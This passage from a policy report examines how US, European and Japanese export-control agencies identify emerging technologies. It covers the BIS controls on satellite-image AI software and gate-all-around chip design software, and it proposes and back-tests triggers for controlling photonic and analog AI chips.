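The search may not have produced much of this list. In the same act, Congress said that the effort to identify technologies should be "in addition to" the traditional work of updating the regimes' lists. BIS adopted the first five controls in May 2019, but Wassenaar members had agreed on them in December 2018, before the comment period on the 14 categories closed. American officials may have proposed some of them after their own review, but the public consultation can't have been the source.

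BIS doesn't count its AI chip and quantum controls among the 47 it credits to the process Congress created to find such technologies. These are its main controls on new kinds of computing, but BIS introduced them in other rules, which was legal because it has general authority to control exports.

The newest of the 47 controls, on machines that make peptides, dates from December 2024. BIS has since added an August 2026 White House list of critical technologies to the Division's page. The list includes "future computing technologies". It also has 14 broad headings, but it does not impose any export controls.

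### Software for analysing satellite images

In January 2020 BIS began requiring a licence for certain software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. This was the only one of the 47 controls that the United States imposed alone. BIS placed the software in its temporary class, the 0Y521 series, which it created in 2012. A control in this class lasts for a year, and BIS can extend it twice if the government is seeking an international control.

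The entry, 0D521, was very narrow. It covered a program only if it did four things:

1. It let the user pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface.
2. It standardised the scale, colour and rotation of these examples.
3. It trained a neural network on them.
4. It used the network to find similar objects by matching their rotational patterns.

The entry covered only programs that had all of these features. A company could therefore have replaced the graphical interface with typed commands and exported the rest of the program without needing a licence under this control.

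Foreign availability was another problem, because programmers anywhere could build a similar tool from free AI software. In 2018 the Defense Department had helped publish xView, a collection of satellite images with about a million labelled objects, to encourage research on this task.

The United States proposed the control at Wassenaar but did not get consensus. BIS extended it in January 2021 and January 2022, then let it expire in January 2023, although Section 1758 would have allowed officials to keep a permanent American control without the regime's agreement.

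The expiry date worked as intended, because a control that other governments wouldn't join ended after three years instead of staying on the list for decades, as 4A004 has. Officials could also have used those years to test the control's effects, but there is little public sign that they did. BIS doesn't appear to have published how many licences companies sought or whether any buyer had to go without the software.

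### Design software for gate-all-around transistors

The control on chip design software was better targeted. A transistor is a switch in which a part called the gate turns a current on and off. In the most advanced chips of the early 2020s, the gate covered three sides of the channel that carries the current. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel, which reduces leakage and lets engineers make transistors smaller. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2021 to control software "specially designed" for developing chips with such transistors, and BIS published the American entry, 3D006, on 15 August 2022.

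Samsung had started making these chips only six weeks earlier. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, didn't begin volume production until late 2025, so the control came about three years before widespread use.

Officials could act this early because the industry had already chosen its next transistor. Chipmakers had put gate-all-around designs in their published plans, and an engineer can tell from a chip's structure whether it uses one. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens also dominated the market for chip design software, with most of the relevant work done in the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) listed this software among the technologies China would need to produce advanced chips independently.

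Photonic and analog chips have none of these advantages. If the industry settled on one design that needed specialised commercial software, a similar control would be much more practical.

Even this entry was hard to define. Engineers use the same programs to design older transistors, so officials had to decide which features made a program "specially designed" for the new type. BIS asked companies for advice on this when it published the rule, and delayed the software entry by two months. In September 2024, BIS extended the control to the know-how for making gate-all-around chips, in the same rule that listed quantum computers.

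It is hard to say how much the software control achieved. Chinese chipmakers couldn't make these transistors in 2022 anyway, and the equipment controls of that October made it harder for them to learn how. The control mattered most for Chinese companies that might have designed a chip at home and paid Samsung or TSMC to make it. The timing also helped, because Russia joined the consensus about two months before it invaded Ukraine, and officials can't count on such timing again.

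### The Emerging Technology Division and its committee

BIS's Emerging Technology Division judges how mature a technology is, whether the United States leads in it, who supplies its parts and whether other countries can provide it. It uses intelligence and trade data, and works with a steering committee that includes the departments of Defense, Energy and State. These criteria are sensible for photonic chips, but BIS doesn't seem to have published an assessment of one or said how many staff are available to write it.

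The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS grew from 403 to 585 funded positions between 2013 and 2024. But Export Administration, the branch that writes rules and reviews licences, only went from 217 to 218. Over the same period, the branch took on new controls on China and Russia, responsibility for some firearms and the search under section 1758. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and by the time of the audit the employees who had worked on it had left.

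More of BIS's longtime senior officials left in 2025, including Matthew Borman, who had signed the 2018 notice and had spent more than three decades at the bureau. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes these departures, along with slower rule-making and less coordination with allies. Timura and Toussaint, who advise exporters, think new officials may be more open to simpler rules. A simple rule for analog chips would be welcome, but someone would still have to work out how to count the chips' operations.

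The Division gets its outside advice from the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee, which looks for technologies that may develop over the next five to ten years. The committee's 2026 charter allows up to 50 members and estimates its annual cost at $27,498, which pays for about a third of one employee's time. Members receive no pay or travel expenses, and all must hold or obtain a high-level security clearance, although the law recommends sufficient clearance for only half. Clearances let members see intelligence about foreign laboratories, but requiring them reduces the number of engineers who can join.

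In March 2026, BIS's page for the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC) listed ten members. They came from universities, defence contractors and two chip-industry companies, Qualcomm and Applied Materials. One member, the materials scientist Juan Claudio Nino, has researched neuromorphic hardware, but none worked for a company that specialises in photonic or analog AI chips.

The committee was scheduled to meet on 2 June 2026, with about 15 minutes open to the public and up to six and a half hours closed (Federal Register, 2026). The notice encouraged participants to name technologies that the government should control but didn't yet. The committee's charter says it should meet at least every 120 days, so the next meeting was due by the end of September. In late November, BIS's page on its *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* showed no upcoming meetings, though the committee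 may have met since June.

That page lists only one other committee, on deregulation and simplification. BIS had seven advisory committees in 2021. One of those missing is the Information Systems committee, which covered computers and chips and still had a meeting scheduled for October 2025. If BIS has closed it, the emerging technology committee could still suggest a control on analog chips, but BIS would have lost the group best placed to help draft the threshold.

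Outsiders also have fewer chances to correct a mistake. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) reported that the public part of each of the previous five committee meetings had lasted less than a minute, with every line muted. Felice Laird, a consultant who used to speak at these sessions, doubted how much they had achieved, because senior officials rarely came. Companies can still send written comments. The reduced access still matters, because BIS learned from companies about the confusion over how to count operations in the 2022 chip rule, and a start-up with an unusual chip is more likely than an official to notice such a problem.

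### Speed, precision and follow-up

The search was slowest in the areas where a control mattered most. Nearly three years after the law passed, *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof 2021), a staff report for a congressional commission on China, found a "significant delay" in forming the list of technologies and little clarity about the method. Part of the delay came from the law, which requires officials to consider whether a control would work and to consult the public first. But BIS could move quickly when it had a specific item in mind. It controlled satellite-image software less than 14 months after the 2018 notice, but had no specific AI chip in mind until 2022.

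The House Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the United States had to act sooner because of a "narrowing window" for steering the development of new technologies away from China. That argument fits technologies that rely on American suppliers, such as chip design software, but is much weaker for photonic chips, which don't rely on them.

BIS wrote its most precise entries when it could point to a physical feature or a particular tool. The satellite-image entry, however, was so specific that it was easy to avoid. The gate-all-around entry was harder to avoid because a company that removed the controlled feature would also remove what the buyer wanted. An entry for analog or photonic chips should also control something the buyer wants. A limit on the number of optical inputs, for example, might be easy to design around, but a limit on how fast a chip runs a large language model would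 be harder to avoid without making the chip less useful.

There is very little public evidence of follow-up. The law requires a report to Congress every 180 days, so 12 or 13 were due by the time of the GAO audit, but BIS had sent ten. GAO based its account of the search largely on BIS's own written answers, and its audit concentrated on staffing and licence reviews. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) found that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce controls for China and Hong Kong, but this finding concerns what happens after a technology is listed. No public audit seems to have checked which technologies the search missed, or whether officials have looked again at analog chips since dropping them from the AI chip entry in 2023.

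Dissatisfaction with BIS has led to proposals that another body identify the technologies to control. Cotoia reports that in November 2021 the congressional commission recommended a new group under the defence secretary.

### How Europe and Japan look for technologies

The European Union divides this work between the European Commission and the member states. In October 2023 the Commission recommended that member states work together to assess the risks of ten technology areas, starting with advanced chips, artificial intelligence, quantum technology and biotechnology. Its description of advanced chips included photonics, which BIS had left out in 2018. The assessments don't automatically lead to controls. However, a member state can list an item on its own for reasons of public security, and other members can then require licences for it based on that listing. A control on photonic chips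 could spread through Europe this way without a vote at Wassenaar.

The British government can add an item to its national control list by regulation, as it did with quantum computers in 2024. Its Government Office for Science does horizon scanning, the search for developments that may later need a policy response, but for the whole government, not specifically for export controls. Britain also screens investments in 17 sensitive areas, including computing hardware, so officials can learn about a chip start-up when someone tries to buy it, even if its products aren't on a control list.

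Japan has gone further in gathering information from companies. Since the end of 2024, it has required them to report to the economy ministry before transferring certain important technologies abroad, including some for making electronic components. The ministry can then discuss the risks with the company and, if necessary, require a licence. A similar reporting requirement for photonic and analog chips would let officials see who wanted to buy the designs before choosing a threshold.

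## Proposed triggers for controlling a new kind of chip

A trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that starts a review or a control. No government appears to have announced one for photonic, analog or neuromorphic chips, and nobody seems to have published a full set. The closest proposals concern quantum computers, digital AI chips or export controls in general, so most need adapting.

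### Published proposals

In *To Restrict, or Not to Restrict, That Is the Quantum Question*, Howell (2023) argued for preparing export controls on quantum computing but not yet imposing them. Developers were pursuing at least 12 ways of building a quantum computer, and these shared few components, so blocking one component could be devastating or irrelevant depending on which design won. Howell wanted the government to decide what it was trying to achieve, pay an organisation to map the supply chain continuously, and give intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department the resources to follow the field.

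Howell also suggested some signs that controls were becoming useful, including joint ventures between American start-ups and Chinese ones linked to the state, a definite American lead, and Chinese efforts to commercialise quantum technology or build it into the armed forces. These are closer to a watch list than to triggers, because she set no levels or dates and some of them conflict. They conflict because an American lead makes a control more effective, while Chinese commercial success makes it less so. Howell was not writing about AI chips, but for photonic ones the signs are mixed, since China is commercialising them and the United States has no clear lead.

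Kevin Wolf, the former export official, has focused on how quickly governments can act once they decide to. In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2024) proposed a new regime of like-minded countries, common standards for the legal powers and staff of their export control agencies, and a full-time American envoy to negotiate matching controls. He also asked Congress to fund an office to study whether controls work, because BIS lacked the resources to evaluate most of its own controls. His proposals apply to export controls in general and don't include a technical trigger.

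The proposal closest to a performance trigger for AI chips is in Gupta and Reddie's *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (2023). They were worried about digital accelerators other than GPUs, such as the Cerebras WSE-2, a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. It keeps its data on the wafer, so the speed of its links to other chips matters little, and they reported that it fell outside the 2022 rule. They wanted the Commerce Department to update its thresholds every two years and reconsider the measures themselves every five. They also wanted the department to monitor the results of MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies run the same AI models on different hardware, and to require a competitive entry from any company seeking an export licence.

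That requirement would not apply to a company whose chip needs no licence, and most photonic and analog chips currently need none. But the idea of a common benchmark extends easily to any chip that can run the models. The 2022 entry was so hard to read that Gupta and Reddie gave its limit for analog chips as 38,400 trillion operations per second, when it was 600 trillion (4,800 ÷ 8).

Two other proposals, neither specific to AI chips, concern how controls should end. Cynthia Cook and Audrey Aldisert of CSIS recommended regular, systematic reviews of the whole US control list, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Researchers Export Controls Need to Be Reengineered to Meet Present Moment* (2025). The National Academies' *Beyond 'Fortress America'* (2009) went further and recommended a sunset clause, under which every item that only the United States controlled would come off the list each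 year unless officials could justify keeping it. Companies could appeal to an independent panel.

One proposal to control photonic chips has no trigger. In October 2024 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider listing these chips at once. They wrote that some experts believe photonic chips could be a thousand times faster than electronic ones. They also cited SinTone, a Beijing company that said it could make photonic chips with materials and equipment already in China. If SinTone is right, an American listing would do little to stop it from making them.

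### Four possible triggers

Officials could watch for a chip that performs well, is sold to a large data centre, enters volume production or attracts military buyers. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Trigger | Data needed | Who holds the data | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a current GPU on a fixed workload | Speed, accuracy and power use on the same model | Chipmaker, testing laboratory | 3 to 12 months after a laboratory gets a sample |
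| First large data-centre purchase | Number of chips, buyer and purpose | Buyer, seller, public tender records | Weeks to a year after the order |
| Volume manufacture | Wafers processed, share that work, chips packaged | Chip factories, packaging companies | 3 to 6 months in allied countries, longer in China |
| Military procurement | Contracts and the chip's role in the equipment | Defence ministries, contractors, intelligence agencies | One year to several |

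**Measured performance** is the most direct evidence that a chip can do a GPU's job, but only if officials choose the tasks used to test it. CSIS's *Controlling Light* cites claims that PACE was up to 100 times as fast as a leading Nvidia GPU and ACCEL 3,000 times as fast, both on narrow tasks. Company forecasts are even less reliable. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Lightmatter said in 2020 that its chips would beat Nvidia's A100 in efficiency and throughput. The processor Lightmatter described five years later was about a fifth as fast as the A100.

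The workload should therefore be a language model of useful size, with a minimum quality of answers. For chips meant for drones and sensors, officials would need a smaller workload. Kashif and colleagues recommend building on NeuroBench, a shared set of tests that records accuracy, delay and energy use for neuromorphic and ordinary chips in the same format. With any of these tests, the laboratory needs a chip to test, and a Chinese company that sells only in China can keep foreigners from obtaining its best one.

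**A large purchase** shows a buyer has risked money on the chip. The threshold for this trigger should depend on measured performance, say the equivalent of 1,000 Nvidia H100s, because thousands of tiny chips may provide little computing power. But public research centres also buy unproven machines to study them, as the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre did with Q.ANT's.

Buyers could also split an order to stay below the level. Tang and Tran describe the same problem with rented computing. Experts told them that if a customer can divide a job among ten clusters, the monitoring threshold may have to be ten times lower, which would subject many more innocent users to checks. Adding up each buyer's orders over a year would be a better remedy for chip purchases than a very low threshold, although it wouldn't catch a buyer who used several front companies.

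**Volume manufacture** gives earlier warning, because factories make chips months before data centres install them. But a photonic factory may be making parts for telephone networks, and even a busy production line may add little computing power, as the estimate for China's CHIPX line showed. Volume manufacture in China may also be a reason not to list the chip, since Chinese buyers would no longer need to import it.

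Officials already get some manufacturing data on digital chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip factories, exporters and data centres to check who their customers are. It also gives factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip is controlled. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that this change affects chips from designers the US government has not approved or authorised. The presumption would not cover a photonic or analog chip made with an older process, so officials would have to ask for its manufacturing data separately.

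**Military procurement** is the closest of these events to the harm that governments fear, but contracts are often secret and equipment takes years to develop. Armed forces and weapons laboratories also buy experimental hardware that never becomes important. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, bought a system with 16 of IBM's TrueNorth neuromorphic chips in 2016, and the US Air Force had one with 64 by 2018. Neither purchase meant that TrueNorth could compete with a GPU. An order for equipment that soldiers will use would be a better trigger, though by then a foreign military might have all the chips it needs.

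### Responses short of a full listing

A trigger that sometimes gives false alarms is still useful if the first response is inexpensive. The least expensive response is a review, which costs exporters almost nothing. Officials test the chip, find out who else makes it and publish a conclusion by a set date.

A reporting duty comes next. Companies would have to tell the government about large sales, or transfers of designs to certain countries, but would not need a licence. Japan already requires such reports for some technologies, and BIS can order American companies to answer surveys about their industry. Officials would learn from the reports who was buying the chips before they had to choose a threshold.

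A control on manufacturing know-how would not restrict sales of finished chips. It makes sense when a company has solved a problem that foreign rivals have not, such as keeping a large analog array accurate for months. It does little good if the method is already published, and it can burden laboratories that employ foreign staff, so officials should name the specific process rather than a broad field such as "photonic computing".

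A licence requirement with an end date would restrict the chips themselves for a limited period. One model is the United States' temporary 0Y521 class, which it created through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012). Items in this class need a licence for export to every country except Canada, and officials judge applications case by case. Some companies complained that three years was too long for a temporary control. BIS replied that three years might occasionally be too short, and let its head extend a control beyond that if national security or foreign policy required. Companies can't use the ordinary appeals process against the classification.

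The end date is therefore less firm than it looks. The National Academies proposed a stricter version in which an item would come off the list if officials missed the deadline. That would prevent another forgotten entry like 4A004, but it could end an important control because an office was understaffed. For a new chip, a reasonable compromise would be to make the first extension automatic and allow further ones only if officials publish a new performance test.

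Full listing, with no end date, should come last. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the Cold War controls under COCOM, found that control regimes grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. Each entry that stays on the list without a good reason leaves officials and allies with less attention for the others.

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* already allows a graded approach, because it lets the Commerce Department choose the level of control for an emerging technology. Manufacture of a new chip or a striking laboratory result could start a review. A large purchase could add a reporting duty, and if the chip had also passed the workload test, it could need a temporary licence.

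### When early listing is worth the cost

A simple rule can help officials decide whether to skip these steps and list a chip now. They should do so if:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the chip will rival GPUs before the next review. L is the security loss that a control would prevent from exports between when the chip becomes a rival and the review. C is the cost of the control over the same period, including lost sales, paperwork and slower research.

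The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a chip has a 5 per cent chance each year of becoming a rival to GPUs. Once it does, uncontrolled exports cause $200 million of harm a year, and a control costs $15 million a year. On average, a chip that becomes a rival does so halfway between reviews, so uncontrolled exports continue for two years if reviews happen every four years, and for six months if they happen every year.

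| | Review every four years | Review every year |
|---|---|---|
| p | 20% | 5% |
| L | $400 million | $100 million |
| p × L | $80 million | $5 million |
| C | $60 million | $15 million |
| List now? | Yes | No |

The chip is equally promising in both columns. More frequent reviews weaken the case for listing it early because they reduce both the chance of a surprise before the next review and, if one occurs, how long exports continue afterwards. The expected loss falls to a sixteenth of its previous value, while the cost of the control falls only to a quarter.

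The same reasoning gives a break-even interval. With T years between reviews, a yearly chance a, a yearly loss b and a yearly cost c, early listing is worthwhile if:

aT × bT/2 > cT, or T > 2c / ab

In the example, 2 × 15 / (0.05 × 200) = 3 years. Officials who review the chip more often than that should wait.

This calculation assumes that a control takes effect as soon as a review shows the need for it. If officials then need another year to draft one, exports under yearly reviews continue for an average of 18 months instead of six. L rises to $300 million and p × L to $15 million, the same as C. If drafting takes three years, p × L is $35 million, and listing now is better. This is the strongest argument for Howell's advice to prepare. A government can wait if it has a tested draft and willing allies, but it may have to list the chip early if it would be starting from nothing.

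Foreign availability can also change the answer. If Chinese suppliers could replace nine-tenths of the exports, L in the four-year case would fall to $40 million and p × L to $8 million, far below the cost. Today's photonic chips are in roughly this position. An early control may also create a foreign competitor that survives after the control ends. If that permanent damage amounted to $25 million, C in the four-year case would rise to $85 million, and officials should wait even without more frequent reviews.

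Nobody can measure p or L accurately, so officials who want a control could choose numbers that justify it. Officials should publish a range for each, or give it to Congress in confidence, and check the old estimates at the next review. An official who had put p at 20 per cent for three cycles without seeing a competitive chip would have to explain the estimate.

### Testing the triggers on GPUs

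The following back-test is the author's own, not a published result. It estimates when each trigger would have fired for GPUs between 2012 and 2022, using information that was public at the time. A trigger counts as timely if it would have fired by May 2019, a year before Nvidia launched the A100. Because GPUs were the new kind of chip then, the performance test compares them with the hardware most researchers were using.

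| Trigger as tested | When it fired for GPUs | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a leading image network at least as fast as the usual hardware | 2012 | Graphcore's AI chips, 2021 |
| A large internet company installs the chip in its data centres for AI | 2015 in the United States, 2017 in China | Microsoft's programmable chips, 2016 |
| Sales for data centres exceed $1 billion in a financial year | Early 2018 | Bitcoin-mining chips, 2018 |
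| Public records show the Chinese military buying the chip for AI | 2022 | None found, but TrueNorth if American military purchases had counted |

The performance trigger would have fired with AlexNet, early enough to start a review but much too early for a licence requirement on mass-market gaming cards. It would have given a false alarm in December 2021, when 16 Graphcore chips trained an image network slightly faster than a server with eight A100s in the MLPerf benchmark. Graphcore never won many customers, and SoftBank bought it in 2024. A test that compared single chips would not have fired, so officials have to specify the unit of comparison as well as the workload.

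The purchase trigger has the best record. Facebook announced servers full of GPUs for AI in December 2015, and in September 2017 Nvidia said that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were installing its V100. Officials with access to company data might have known sooner, since Google reportedly ordered about 40,000 GPUs for AI in 2014, though the public learned of it only years later. Microsoft's purchases would have caused a false alarm. By 2016 it was putting programmable chips in most of its new servers and using some of them for AI. The chips remained useful but did not replace GPUs.

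Without the limit to AI, the purchase trigger would have given many more false alarms. In 2013, for example, China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer used 48,000 of Intel's Xeon Phi processors, a line that Intel later abandoned. The manufacturing trigger has a similar weakness. Nvidia reported $1.9 billion of data-centre sales in February 2018, early enough for officials to act. But makers of Bitcoin-mining chips, which can't run a neural network, were also selling billions of dollars' worth of hardware, much of it for data centres built for mining.

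Military procurement would have been too late as a trigger. Detailed public evidence that the Chinese military was buying Nvidia's chips for AI appeared in June 2022, when researchers at Georgetown University published an analysis of the military's purchase records from 2020. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier, so a test based on public evidence puts this trigger at a greater disadvantage than the others.

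A trigger requiring both good performance and a large purchase would have worked best. It would have fired for GPUs in 2015 and excluded all the false alarms in the table. Graphcore lacked a large enough buyer, mining chips can't train networks, and neither Microsoft's programmable chips nor TrueNorth could match GPUs at training. The trigger would also have correctly fired for Google's TPU, but Google did not sell that chip at the time, so an export control would have had little to restrict.

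A review in 2015 could have led to a reporting duty on sales to China in 2017 and a draft limit before the A100 appeared. But these tests were chosen with hindsight, and GPUs are only one technology. GPU buyers were large American companies that publicly announced what they had built. A photonic chip might first succeed in a Chinese data centre whose operator did not disclose it, and the purchase trigger would then depend on intelligence.

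### Stockpiling, staff and allies

One objection to publishing triggers is that rivals could use them to decide what to buy before a control arrives. Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory when they expected a restriction, and a public trigger would make restrictions easier to predict. The risk is smaller for a new chip, because units stockpiled before it competes with GPUs soon become outdated. It is greater for factory equipment, which stays useful for many years.

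Governments could announce the type of event that would trigger controls but keep the exact level secret. They could also shorten the time between the trigger and the control. If purchases reached the trigger level, the Commerce Department could tell the few companies that make the chip to stop shipping it without a licence, then write a general rule. The August 2022 letter to Nvidia worked this way, but it gave the company a head start on designing around the rule. A workload test would have been harder to design around than a limit on link speed.

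The shortage of engineers is a more serious problem, and it isn't limited to BIS. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) wrote that America's allies had even fewer people for their size, and that all of them would have to hire many more specialists in new technologies. Even the House committee that wanted photonic chips added to the control list asked the Commerce Department what knowledge and talent it would need to assess them.

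Triggers can help a government make better use of its engineers. Clerks and trade analysts can monitor purchases and production, and send a chip to a laboratory only when the numbers are large. Gupta and Reddie suggest a standing committee of technical experts to help with licence decisions. The committee could also choose the workloads. Howell proposes having an industry consortium or a specialist data company map supply chains. A consortium for photonic chips would know the suppliers well, but a control might hurt its members, so officials should check its work against customs and company records.

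Consensus regimes are too slow for a trigger that requires action within months. Wolf would keep them and let like-minded members adopt matching controls outside them, as they did with quantum computers. He points out that the Australia Group, the only one of the four main regimes without Russia or China, is the only one that has made substantial changes recently. Wolf and Weinstein add that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, allied governments changed their export laws and set up joint enforcement in months instead of years.

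Governments would unite much less readily over a photonic chip than over an invasion. At export control conferences abroad, Wolf found that most people did not see the security reason for the American chip controls. They told him that GPUs were for games and data centres, and many suspected that Washington wanted to help its own companies. Agreeing on a trigger in advance could reduce that suspicion. If Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States chose the workload and the purchase level while none of their companies was close to reaching them, no government could easily claim later that another had designed the test to hurt its industry. Wolf doesn't propose this, but it fits his view that allies will adopt a control only if they believe it serves their own security. The four governments could also agree to start with a joint review, which would commit them to much less than a ban and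 wouldn't require new powers over exports.
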